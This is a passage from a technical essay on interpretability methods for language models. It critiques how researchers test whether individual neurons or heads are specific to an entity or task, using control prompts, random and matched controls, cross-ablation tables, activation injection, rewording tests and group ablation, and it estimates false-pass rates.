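Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, showed how much the choice of control prompts matters when testing edited models. They found that after an edit placing the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre could lead the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". CounterFact's control prompts never mention the edited subject, so they miss such errors. Their harder version, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each control prompt.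 For example, the prompt for Montesquieu's mother tongue comes after the statement that Darrieux's is English.

The score is the share of control prompts on which the model finds the correct answer more probable than the one introduced by the edit. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it was:

| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Edited by constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
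| Edited by ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Edited by MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited model also does worse on the harder prompts, so each edit should be compared with its score in the top row. On the easy test, ROME lowers the score by 0.04 and MEMIT by 0.01. On the hard test, they lower it by 0.30 and 0.23, while fine-tuning lowers it by only 0.09. MEMIT therefore looks the most specific of the three on the easy test but is clearly worse than fine-tuning on the hard one.

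A trust filter could also use a control prompt that begins "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" and then asks where Donald Trump was born. The Obama neuron is active on the first sentence, so ablating it could disturb the answer about Trump. The experimenter should also run the same prompts without ablation, because the extra sentence itself makes the question harder.

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found an even stricter control in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. They trained a small transformer on Sudoku solutions written as sequences of moves. In its last MLP block, they identified 91 neurons that each activate when only one digit remains possible for a particular cell. The neuron raises the scores of all nine moves in that cell. Earlier layers have usually already ranked the right digit first, so the neuron's role is to make the model choose that cell.

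They collected 1,000 boards with two such cells. On each board they took the cell the model was about to fill and replaced the activation of its neuron (or neurons, since ten cells have two) with an average. The raw score for the right move in that cell fell by 11.4, and its probability fell by 0.59. The raw score for the right move in the other cell rose by 0.66.

The target and control are measured in the same run and at the same token, so the ablation changes the model's state identically for both. The control therefore can't be unaffected just because the neuron was inactive. Raw scores are also the right measure to compare, because probabilities must add up to 1. When the target's score falls, the control's probability rises even if the ablation leaves its score unchanged.

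The neurons are in the final MLP block, where no later layer can spread or repair the damage from ablating them, and the model handles only Sudoku. Ablating a neuron in layer 2 of a general language model will rarely give such a clean result. But an experimenter can come close by naming both Obama and Trump in the opening sentence and then asking about each separately, because the ablated state is the same until the questions diverge.

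Accuracy can also miss damage to a control task. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ablated five attention heads in OLMo 1B and tested the model on completing a sentence with a year later than the one given. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points, but the gap between the average raw scores of valid and invalid years shrank by 2.0, from about 5. If this task had been a control, a filter based on accuracy would have detected almost no harm. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues address this problem by comparing the model's whole distribution over next tokens before and after the edit. For MEMIT in GPT-J, this measure of damage was about eleven times as large on the harder prompts as on the easy ones.

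### Random neurons from the same layers

The most common way to vary the neuron is to ablate random ones from the same layer, which estimates how much damage an arbitrary intervention there would do. When the ablation multiplies the neuron's activation, though, this comparison is often far too easy to pass, because most random neurons barely activate on the target's name. If the candidate's activation there is 4, a random neuron's is 0.05 and their output weight vectors are equally long, the same multiplier makes a change eighty times larger for the candidate. More damage from the candidate may then show only that larger changes do more damage.

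Random controls can also be too harsh, or vary too much to show whether an effect is specific. Xu tested groups of attention heads in three models, each with about a billion active parameters. For each group, Xu drew ten random sets of the same size from the same layers. The "name" task below asks the model to complete a sentence like the one about Mary and John, and the "sequence" task asks for the next item in a series such as the days of the week. The last column, calculated from Xu's figures, shows how many standard deviations separate the selected heads from the random average.

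| Model and task | Accuracy lost, selected heads | Accuracy lost, ten random sets | Ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, name | 18 points | 0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
| OLMo, name | 17 points | 9.6 ± 8.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, sequence | 81 points | 57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Pythia, sequence | 38 points | 21.0 ± 29.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The first row is good evidence that the selected heads matter. The large drop in the third row is much weaker evidence, because all five selected heads are in OLMo's first layer, which does essential processing of the input, and removing almost any five heads there causes severe damage on the task. Xu's original comparison used a single random set, whose removal lowered the score by 41 points, so removing the selected heads seemed to do twice as much damage as removing heads at random. In Pythia, the effect of removing random sets ranged from a gain of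 1 point to a loss of 73, so removing at least one of them did far more harm than removing the selected heads.

Xu summarises these comparisons as ratios, which can mislead. Pythia has a higher ratio than OLMo on the sequence task, but its selected heads stand out less from the random ones. The ratio of 34 is also unreliable because its denominator is an average of only half a point, and with ten draws that vary by 5.1 points, that average is uncertain by about 1.6 points. Reporting the spread and the candidate's rank among the random draws is better. With only ten draws, though, even the rank is weak evidence, since a candidate no different from the others would come first one time in eleven.

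Xu's warning about early layers matters because nearly all of Yona and colleagues' candidates are in layers 0 to 5. But it applies less strongly to single neurons, because one neuron is a much smaller part of an MLP block than five heads are of a layer's attention block. For single neurons, the bigger problem is probably that many controls barely activate, and drawing several hundred controls does not solve it.

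### Matching the size of the push

A fairer control neuron shifts the state as far as the candidate does. At a given multiplier, its activation times the length of its written vector $w$ must equal the candidate's, on the same prompts and at the same tokens. Matching activation alone is not enough. Suppose the candidate has an activation of 4 and a vector of length 1. A control with the same activation but a vector of length 0.25 shifts the state only a quarter as far, while one with an activation of 8 and a vector of length 0.5 shifts it the same distance.

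If ablating matched neurons harms recall about Obama much less than ablating the candidate does, the candidate's effect is not simply the result of a large disturbance in that layer. But neurons that are strongly active on Obama's name are more likely than most to have something to do with Obama, so a control neuron whose ablation damages recall about Obama but not about Trump may be a second genuine neuron. Rejecting the candidate because it does no more damage than such a control would be wrong, so the experimenter should check how ablating each control neuron affects recall about other subjects.

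There may also be no match. The candidate had the highest score in the whole model, and nothing else in its layer may be nearly as active on the same name. In that case the experimenter can take the vector of another neuron and add it to the state by hand, scaled to the right length. The same trick works on the control prompt. If ablation shifts the state by $-16w$ at the end of "Barack Obama", the experimenter can add $-16w$ at the end of "Donald Trump", where the neuron is normally quiet. Together these give four conditions with equal pushes. A vector that is specific to Obama should produce this pattern:

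| Direction of the push | Facts about Obama | Facts about Trump |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate's vector | lost | kept |
| Another neuron's vector | kept | kept |

If the candidate's vector also destroys the model's recall of facts about Trump, then the selectivity under the multiplier came from the neuron not firing on Trump's name. The neuron would still be a good detector of Obama's name, but its output would not be specific to him. If another neuron's vector destroys recall of facts about Obama just as effectively, the model may be fragile at that point. Farrell and colleagues made some of these comparisons in their experiment with swapped vectors. Yona and colleagues report none for their neurons.

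### Neurons selected for other targets

Another comparison uses neurons that the same procedure selected for other targets, since they share any biases in the ranking. Ablating each candidate and testing every target gives a full cross-ablation table. The invented table below extends the Texas example and shows the recall lost, in percentage points.

| Ablated neuron | Texas | Oklahoma | Paris | Trump |
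|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas candidate | 80 | 65 | 3 | 1 |
| Oklahoma candidate | 4 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris candidate | 2 | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| Trump candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 75 |

A trust filter compares the effects of ablating one candidate on recall about different states, which form a row of the results table. Ablating the Texas candidate lowers recall by 80 points for Texas but also by 65 for Oklahoma, so the filter should reject it. A column instead compares the effects of ablating different candidates on recall about one state. The Texas column looks excellent because recall about Texas falls by 80 points when the Texas candidate is ablated and by at most 4 when any other candidate is. The 65-point drop appears in the Oklahoma column, although it is not evidence against the Oklahoma candidate.

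*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Li and Subramani, defines its *specificity gap* by column. Write $\Delta_A^B$ for the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the researchers ablate the units selected for task $B$. With $n$ tasks, the gap for $A$ is

$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

In the invented table, the gap is 78 points for Texas, whose neuron is unspecific, and 38 for Oklahoma, whose neuron is specific. Calculated along the rows, the gap is 57 for the Texas candidate and 58 for the Oklahoma one, because averaging over controls partly hides the damage to Oklahoma. The average over all targets is 65 points either way, since it equals the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of all other cells. An average gap is therefore a reasonable summary of a whole procedure, but it can't replace the full row when deciding whether to keep one neuron.

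Li and Subramani also measured *necessity*, which compares the selected units with random ones. If $S$ is the selected set, $C$ is a random set of the same size and composition from outside it, and $\text{acc}$ is the accuracy that remains after ablation, then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(C) - \text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\text{intact model})}.$$

They computed both measures for five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the Mary-and-John task, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of school science questions. They ran the procedure once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) as the units and once with single neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked the model's units and took the top 10 per cent. They selected the units that made the top 10 per cent in at least half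 of the examples, set them all to zero together, and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

| Units | Ranking method | Necessity | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components | Relevance propagation | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
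| Neurons | Relevance propagation | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The top row shows how random controls can mislead. These components had the highest necessity in the table, yet ablating the set for a different task did almost as much harm, because the sets for different tasks were largely the same. In Llama-3.2-3B, the set for addition contained all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. A random set drawn from outside it cannot contain any MLP blocks, so the control cannot match its composition. Removing every MLP block unsurprisingly did more damage than removing some attention heads. Only the comparison with other tasks showed that the set was not specific to addition.

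Neurons did much better, but a gap of about 30 points between ablating a task's own neurons and ablating another task's does not show that the effects are isolated to one task. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons reduced accuracy on the colour and science tasks by 55 to 72 per cent, and ablating another task's neurons still reduced it by 26 to 31 per cent. The Mary-and-John task was an exception, since ablating its own neurons left accuracy unchanged. The sets are also large, averaging about 2,200 neurons in that model, so the result does not carry over directly to a single neuron.

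The neurons behind a task also varied greatly from one example to the next. Typically, only 3.9 or 4.5 per cent of the neurons that ranked highly for one example belonged to the task's recurring set, depending on the ranking method, compared with 78 to 89 per cent for components. A neuron that passes the filter on two questions may therefore contribute little to the next ten. The filter should measure damage on questions that weren't used in the ranking, and on enough of them to show whether the neuron contributes consistently.

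The main result did not depend on the ablation method. For neurons, the specificity gaps under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of at least 0.85. This correlation measures how well the two methods agree on specificity, not whether necessary units are usually specific. The top row of the table shows that they need not be. Li and Subramani note that shared components may explain why edits to a model also affect other facts, and they cite CounterFact+ as evidence consistent with this.

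A full table for Yona and colleagues' candidates would pair 200 neurons with 200 subjects. At two questions per subject, that is 80,000 short runs for each multiplier, which the single GPU they used could handle. Most entries would be close to zero simply because the neuron barely activates on an unrelated name, as with the Paris neuron on Obama's name. The informative entries would be those for related subjects. For example, New York and New York City have different top neurons in layer 1. The New York City neuron passed and the New York neuron failed, but the published verdicts don't show whether suppressing the New York City neuron also damages recall about New York.

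### Control datasets for unwanted explanations

A cross-ablation table with large effects only on the diagonal can still mislead if the targets differ in more than one way. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, made such tables for six cultures in four models. Suppressing a culture's neurons made the model worse at predicting text from that culture, with little effect on the others, and suppressing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. But each culture was paired with a different language, so the results could have reflected language rather than culture. The researchers therefore ranked neurons separately for language, using Wikipedia text, and removed from the culture sets any neurons that were also selected for language. Suppressing the remaining neurons, on average 57 per cent of those selected for culture, produced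 about three-quarters of the original effect in Llama-3.1-8B.

That is a sensible correction, but it removes only the neurons that the language ranking finds. A table with two cultures that share a language would be a more direct test. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 12B and could not reproduce the reported concentration of culture neurons in upper layers. Suppressing the neurons also had a negligible effect on answers to questions about culture. They suggest that these neurons mainly respond to patterns of words typical of a culture. If so, the effects in the tables were specific to those word patterns rather than to cultural knowledge.

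Their own method is meant to remove such neurons before any ablation, using two control datasets. They first scored each neuron by its estimated contribution to the right answer on multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries. Then they deleted the questions' content, leaving only the answer options and instructions, and scored the neurons again. Subtracting the second score from the first removes neurons that only help the model handle multiple-choice questions.

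The other dataset targets neurons that respond to country names. In one of its short passages, Matthew applies for internships in two countries and only one company replies. The model has to name the country he went to, which requires it to recognise a country's name and retain it, but not to know anything about the country. Yamamoto and colleagues discarded the top 1 per cent of neurons on this task.

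They suppressed the remaining neurons, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, and compared the result with suppressing ten random draws of neurons. The cultural questions come from topics that were not used to select the neurons. Each cell gives the model's accuracy in per cent when it is intact, when the selected neurons are suppressed, and when random neurons are suppressed.

| Model | Cultural questions | Commonsense questions |
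|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2 / 37.9 / 63.6 | 79.7 / 75.1 / 79.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 / 35.8 / 65.5 | 81.8 / 75.2 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.2 / 32.2 / 57.8 | 76.7 / 52.0 / 72.8 |

The effects on culture and common sense are well separated in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama, suppressing the selected neurons lowered culture scores by 28 points and common-sense scores by 25, so the control datasets that worked for the other two models left many general-purpose neurons in Llama's selection. The models still named the right country in the internship passages almost every time, which suggests that the country-name filter worked and that the problem in Llama has another cause.

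An entity study could use the same kind of passage. For example, Obama and Trump are both invited to a dinner, only Obama comes, and the model has to identify who came. If suppressing the Obama neuron makes the model fail, the neuron is probably involved in reading the name, so its effect on answers to questions about his life is weaker evidence that it gives access to facts.

A control dataset can also contain some of the target by accident. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that one of the commonsense questions asks in which island country ferrets are popular (Great Britain). Losing that answer counts as damage to common sense in the table, but it could equally be a loss of cultural knowledge. Before a filter rejects a neuron for harming a control, it helps to check which questions the model now gets wrong.

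## Testing the verdicts: activating neurons and changing the wording

After suppressing neurons, Yona and colleagues activated them in questions that didn't name the subject. A neuron is less likely to pass this test by accident, because very few interventions will make a model answer "Michelle" when nothing in the text mentions Obama.

### Switching a neuron on

For neuron 10941 in layer 2, the Obama candidate, the test has four steps:

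1. The model reads "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?", and the researchers record the probability of the right answer.
2. They replace the name with the letter X.
3. At the X, they overwrite the activations of all the neurons in layer 2 with averages over many subjects. The X now resembles a well-known subject, but no particular one.
4. They set neuron 10941 to a value based on its activation for Obama, and record the probability again.

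Because of step 3, a success shows only that the neuron can turn an unspecified subject into Obama. As Yona and colleagues state explicitly, it doesn't show that the neuron could create a subject from nothing.

The value in step 4 is

$$m + \beta\,(v - m),$$

where $m$ is the neuron's average activation over many subjects, $v$ is its activation for Obama and $\beta$ is the strength of the injection. At a strength of 1 the neuron gets exactly the value it has when Obama's name is present. Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each subject: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 200. If $m$ is 0.1 and $v$ is 4, the highest strength sets the activation to about 780. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the neuron's written vector has length 1 and the rest of the state has length 20. At a strength of 1 the neuron supplies a small part of the state. At 200, the next block reads almost nothing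 but the neuron's vector. A success at that strength is good evidence that later layers treat the vector as a sign of Obama, but it doesn't show that the neuron's ordinary contribution would be enough.

The test was scored on the 109 questions for which the model had a right answer in its top five when it saw the real name. Injecting the right neuron put a right answer back in the top five for 69 of them (63.3 per cent). The average state did so for only 2 (1.8 per cent) with no neuron set, and also for 2 with another subject's neuron. So hardly any of these answers are easy to guess without knowing the subject.

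Allowing five places makes some questions easy to pass, though. The wives of all five American presidents from Bill Clinton to Joe Biden would fit, so a neuron for recent presidents in general could pass the question about Obama's spouse. Injecting Trump's neuron would be a good check, because if it is really a general presidents neuron, it would also bring up "Michelle". A neuron for an unrelated city would not reveal the problem. It would also help to record what the wrong neuron produces. If Trump's neuron leads the model to answer "Melania", the run counts as a success for Trump as well as a control for Obama.

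Yona and colleagues report each subject's result at whichever of the nine strengths worked best, and they acknowledge that this may be optimistic. How large could the bias be? If an irrelevant neuron succeeds 1.8 per cent of the time at any given strength, nine independent attempts would give it a success rate of

$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^9 \approx 0.15.$$

Neighbouring strengths have similar effects, so the true figure is probably lower. Luck of this kind can't explain 63 per cent, but that figure does overstate how often the injection would work if the strength had to be fixed in advance. The comparison is also fair only if the wrong neurons had the same nine attempts, which the description of the experiment doesn't make clear. For subjects with two usable questions, an easy remedy is to choose the strength on one question and score it on the other.

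### Accepted neurons that fail

The study also gives a verdict for each subject, using the earlier rule that injection must restore at least 30 per cent of the answer's usual probability. In Qwen2.5-7B, 75 of the 131 accepted neurons succeeded. The counts below allow up to five neurons per subject, but the extra neurons made a difference for only one subject in Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives the results of a wording test discussed later.

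| Model | Accepted by the filter | Succeeded in injection | Share | Same top neuron after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 57% | – |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 62% | 30% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 36% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 13% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 13% | 40% |

There are too few neurons to make the difference between OLMo and Qwen2.5-7B meaningful. The low rates in Llama and Mistral are a real difference, and they count against the filter, since seven out of eight accepted neurons in these models failed the next test. OLMo's plotted ablation curves were less selective than Qwen2.5-7B's, yet its neurons did at least as well in injection, so clean ablation curves and successful injections evidently don't have to occur together.

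Some of the 75 successes are weaker than they look. Among the 79 subjects with at least one question that the model could answer, 42 succeeded. If the same rule produced both counts, the other 33 successes came from the 52 subjects for which the right answer was not in the top five even with the real name. That would be a success rate of 63 per cent, against 53 per cent for the first group. The likely reason is that the rule compares the injection with the real name. If the real name gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 per cent, the injection only has to reach 0.03 per cent.

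Some of the 56 accepted neurons that failed may be false passes. For these, a multiplier of −3 may have disrupted recall by pushing the model's state outside its usual range, even though the neuron's vector carries no information about the subject. Others may be necessary for recall but not sufficient. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) shows that this is common even for a much larger part of the model than one neuron.

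The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looked for the earliest layer at which the state at her name already contained everything needed to answer "German". On average this was between layers 4 and 5 in Llama and around layer 8 in Qwen3. Replacing the state from that layer on with the state for somebody else, such as Bill Gates, made the model lose the right answer in more than 99 per cent of cases. They then tried the reverse, using Gates's states up to that layer and Merkel's from there on. Llama failed to give the right answer in 44.5 per cent of cases and Qwen3 in 56 per cent. In those cases the right answer also depended on the earlier states at her name, which attention can carry to later words.

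If the complete state at a name fails about half the time, a single neuron will often fail too, even if it is genuine. To make failures easier to interpret, the experimenter could give the X Obama's complete state from layer 2 onwards before trying neuron 10941 alone. If the model still can't name his wife, injection is a poor test for that question, and a failure there isn't evidence against the neuron. If the complete state works and the neuron alone doesn't, the neuron is at best one of several contributors.

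The 30 per cent threshold is a lenient standard for sufficiency. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models match verbs to singular and plural subjects, counts a component as sufficient only if changing its activations has roughly the same effect as changing the subject word. By that standard, the injection for Obama would have to work about as well as putting his name back.

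Yona and colleagues report no injection results for the 69 rejected neurons, so we can't tell whether passing the filter predicts success in injection. If 39 of the 69 also succeeded, matching the rate for accepted neurons, the filter would be no help in predicting which neurons can bring up facts, but if only three did, it would look very good. Testing each rejected neuron at all nine strengths on two questions would take 1,242 short runs, plus controls.

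Injecting activations can change a model's output even when ablation does not, so some rejected neurons could well pass an activation test. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* reports that replacing its selected neurons' activations with their averages had little effect. But giving those neurons the values they had on other texts changed the classifier's verdict on human writing 10 to 16 times as often as doing the same to random neurons.

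### Other spellings, languages and versions

The Obama neuron might respond to the word "Obama" rather than to the person. To find out, Yona and colleagues changed how the prompts referred to a subject and ranked all the neurons again. Neuron 10941 still ranked first for most misspelled and rephrased versions of "Barack Obama". Neuron 11955 in layer 2 ranked first for both "FBI" and the agency's full name, and neuron 231 in layer 1 ranked first for "Paris" in several languages and scripts.

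A misspelling such as "Barak Obama" is weak evidence, because the last word is unchanged and the score uses activations at the end of the name. The acronym is much better evidence, because "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" have no word in common, so a neuron that ranks first for both can't be responding to one particular string. The same is true of Paris written in Latin and Chinese characters, which is impressive for a neuron in the second layer.

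But such a neuron may still respond to something broader than the subject. A neuron for law enforcement agencies would also rank first for both "FBI" and the full name. The test should therefore include similar but distinct subjects as well as different names for the same subject. The top neuron should stay the same when the full name replaces "FBI", but change when "CIA" replaces "FBI" or "Michelle Obama" replaces "Barack Obama". The list of candidates already contains one failure of this kind, since Troy and Helen of Troy share a neuron. The published examples for Qwen2.5-7B cover one person, one organisation and one city. The FBI isn't among the 200 subjects, so its neuron has no published verdict from the filter.

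Ranking the neurons again also tests only association. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests causation for arithmetic. The researchers found the neurons that ranked highly whether a problem appeared as symbols, text or code. Replacing the activations of this shared set with averages quickly ruined the model's arithmetic, while doing the same to an equally large random set had little effect. When they instead averaged out everything else in the late MLP blocks, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough for nearly full performance on addition and subtraction. The equivalent test for Obama would be to suppress neuron 10941 and ask about "the 44th president of the United States". If the model still answers correctly, the neuron helps it read the name. If recall fails there too, the neuron has more to do with the person.

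In the other model families, the same neuron came first after 30 to 50 per cent of the rewordings. Chance agreement would be practically zero, but these rates are far below what a fixed link between a subject and a neuron would produce. The measure is strict, since a neuron that drops from first place to second counts as a failure. With only ten attempts for each kind of rewording, the order of the models is uncertain. Llama has the highest agreement but one of the two lowest rates of successful injection, which is another reason not to treat the tests as interchangeable.

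Instruction tuning changes the model instead of the prompt. The top neuron stayed the same for 190 of the 200 subjects, but this doesn't help to decide what the neurons respond to. Further training adjusts a model's existing weights, so a neuron that detects the word "Troy" in the original would probably still detect it afterwards. In nine of the ten exceptions, the new top neuron was in a different layer, so a small change to the weights was enough to replace the "entity cell" for these subjects.

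### The Donkey Kong transistor

A deeper objection is that a component may have no special connection with a behaviour, even if suppressing the component reliably removes that behaviour and spares the others. Jonas and Kording (2017) made this point in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the results of neuroscience methods against the truth.

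They ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and damaged the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time by forcing each one permanently on. They counted a game as lost if the chip never drew its first frame.

| Games lost | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the total.) The 186 transistors in the third row would pass a trust filter. Each is necessary for one game, both control games survive, and the chip as a whole still works. Someone might therefore call them Donkey Kong transistors or Pitfall transistors. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game. If only Donkey Kong's start-up code uses an operation, damage to that operation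 will stop only Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording expect the pattern not to hold for other games. The table already gives some evidence of this, since the 200 transistors that stopped two games would have looked specific to one of them if the only control had been the game that survived.

A neuron could wrongly pass a trust filter in the same way. Perhaps neuron 10941 helps the model join a rare first name to a rare surname, so that questions about Obama depend on it but questions about Trump do not. The comparison with transistors may even understate the problem, since engineers designed the chip out of transistors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that neural networks do not naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers.

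Jonas and Kording say they would have learned far more from damaging transistors if they could have isolated a single operation, for instance by making the chip repeat the same calculation at every step, or controlled exactly which code it was running. This kind of control is easier with a language model, because an experimenter can change only the name in a question, from Obama to Trump or to another man with a rare name. A dozen well-chosen controls would test the explanation about rare names.

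A second answer is that researchers can measure how every neuron responds to as many inputs as they like. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists this first among the advantages of studying artificial networks. On its own, this answer is weaker than it seems, because Jonas and Kording also recorded every transistor. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. But Jonas and Kording had little variety in their inputs, since they used only three games and simulated only the start of each. A researcher can record neuron 10941 on millions of sentences and see whether it is also active on other rare names.

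Injection is the best answer to the comparison with transistors. Switching on a supposed Donkey Kong transistor during Space Invaders would not make the chip draw Donkey Kong, because the transistor contains nothing about that game. Switching on the right neuron did bring up facts about the right subject in most of the questions that the model could answer. The comparison is much weaker for neurons that succeed on such questions and outperform the neurons of closely related subjects. If an accepted neuron fails in injection, it remains a serious possibility that the neuron is like the transistor.

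### Why genuine neurons fail the filter

False rejections are harder to study than false passes, because researchers rarely look again at candidates they have dropped. At least some of the 69 candidates rejected in Qwen2.5-7B were probably rejected for reasons other than the neuron being irrelevant.

One cause may be that the model never knew the answers. If recall about a subject starts near zero, suppressing a neuron can't lower it much, and a score that measures loss relative to the starting level will be mostly noise. Yona and colleagues report how many questions the model could answer for accepted subjects, but not for rejected ones. Low initial recall may explain why neuron 17460 passed for Troy but failed for Helen of Troy. The neuron and the ablation were the same in both cases, so the difference may lie in the questions.

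Two questions per subject are also very few. Suppose that suppressing a genuine neuron spoils each answer independently with probability 0.7, and the rule requires more than half of the answers to be spoiled. With two questions, both answers must be spoiled, so the filter rejects the neuron 51 per cent of the time. With ten questions, it rejects the neuron 15 per cent of the time.

Knowledge may also be spread over several places. Hochman and colleagues found that the model typically had to process the state at a name through several layers before it could answer, about five in Llama and seven in Qwen3. For roughly 80 per cent of the facts they tested, a second set of layers, usually deeper, could produce the right answer without the first set. If a model can sometimes answer without using whole layers, suppressing one neuron in layer 2 may well have no visible effect. This is only a possible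 cause, because they forced the model to use the second set by overwriting the states in other layers, and they leave open whether it ever does so in normal operation. Self-repair and near-duplicate neurons, both discussed earlier, can also hide a genuine contribution.

Finally, the filter tests only the top-ranked neuron for each subject. When it rejects the candidate for California, it rules out only one of half a million neurons, and the second-ranked neuron might have passed.

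### Ablating neurons in groups

When several neurons share a function, the obvious remedy is to suppress them together. Single and group ablation have given different results before. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes two 2018 studies that tested whether a network depends more on units that respond selectively to one class of input. Neither study found that it did when removing one unit at a time, but one also removed units cumulatively and found that selective units were mildly beneficial.

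In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, one in each of six layers, that makes the model continue with a word starting with a vowel after "an" ("an essential", not "an crucial"). They switched off all the other MLP neurons in those six layers, except four that matter for a large share of all text, and tried all 64 on/off combinations of the six on 100 prompts. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 if the model's predictions for the next token don't change. In the table, A, B and C are neurons in layers 14, 5 and 12.

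| Neurons of the group still active | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except A and B | 0.65 |
| All except A, B and C | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |
| Only A | 0.68 |
| Only A and B | 0.07 |
| Only B and C | about 0.2 |

A filter that silenced these neurons one at a time would reject all six, including A, which can produce most of the effect alone. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". By contrast, in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so single ablation would have found it.

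The number of combinations doubles with every neuron added. Six neurons and 100 prompts take 6,400 runs, ten neurons would take about 100,000, and twenty would take more than 100 million. Choosing the group also takes a lot of computation, because the top 50 neurons for one subject form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Every group that researchers test is another chance of a false pass. Larger groups are also more likely to damage the controls, since each neuron may have other functions.

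Silencing the whole group and then restoring its members one at a time takes fewer runs, seven per prompt for six neurons. In the vowel group, restoring A alone lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, so this method finds the neuron that removing one at a time would miss. It will miss neurons that work only in combination. It is still worth doing whenever a group passes the filter, because the group's pass is not evidence for each member, and a useless neuron added to five useful ones would pass with them.

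Shilov and colleagues find groups of neurons automatically by looking for those that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions across ten million prompts. Their method can't yet find groups behind names, because it examines only the last token of each prompt, while the candidates of Yona and colleagues act at the name. A simpler start would be to suppress the five highest-ranked neurons for each rejected subject together, and then inject them together. Yona and colleagues injected the top five for accepted subjects and found almost no gain over injecting only the top one. But a single-neuron filter tends to reject subjects whose facts depend on several neurons, so a gain is more likely to appear among the rejected subjects.

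## Estimating how many accepted neurons are false

In Qwen2.5-7B, 131 of 200 candidates passed the filter. The number of false passes depends on the null pass rate $f$, the share of neurons with no role in the target that would still pass. Yona and colleagues don't report $f$.

If none of the 200 candidates were genuine, about $200f$ would still pass, so we should expect at most $200f$ false passes. At $f$ = 5%, that is 10 neurons, which is 8% of the 131 accepted in Qwen2.5-7B but 25% of the 40 accepted in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. At $f$ = 20%, it is 40 neurons, as many as were accepted in either of those two models.

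The number of rejections gives a tighter limit. For every $f$ irrelevant neurons that pass, $1-f$ fail, so if the filter rejected $R$ candidates, the expected number of false passes is at most about

$$R \cdot \frac{f}{1-f}.$$

The limit assumes that the filter never rejects a genuine neuron. If some rejected candidates are genuine, the filter tested fewer irrelevant ones, so there are fewer false passes.

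| $f$ | Simple limit, $200f$ | Qwen2.5-7B (69 rejected) | Llama or Mistral (160 rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 10 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 20 | 7.7 | 18 |
| 20% | 40 | 17 | 40 |

The same filter can therefore produce a mostly sound list in one model and a worthless one in another.

A confidence interval for the pass count does not show how many accepted neurons are false. The 95 per cent interval for 131 out of 200 runs from about 59 to 72 per cent. It covers only sampling error, meaning how far the share might move with another 200 subjects of the same kind. A filter that passed two-thirds of all neurons, whatever they did, would give about the same interval. Even the estimate of sampling error is approximate, because Yona and colleagues did not draw their subjects at random. They started with countries, cities and widely known people, then filled the rest of the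 list by popularity.

### Sending irrelevant neurons through the filter

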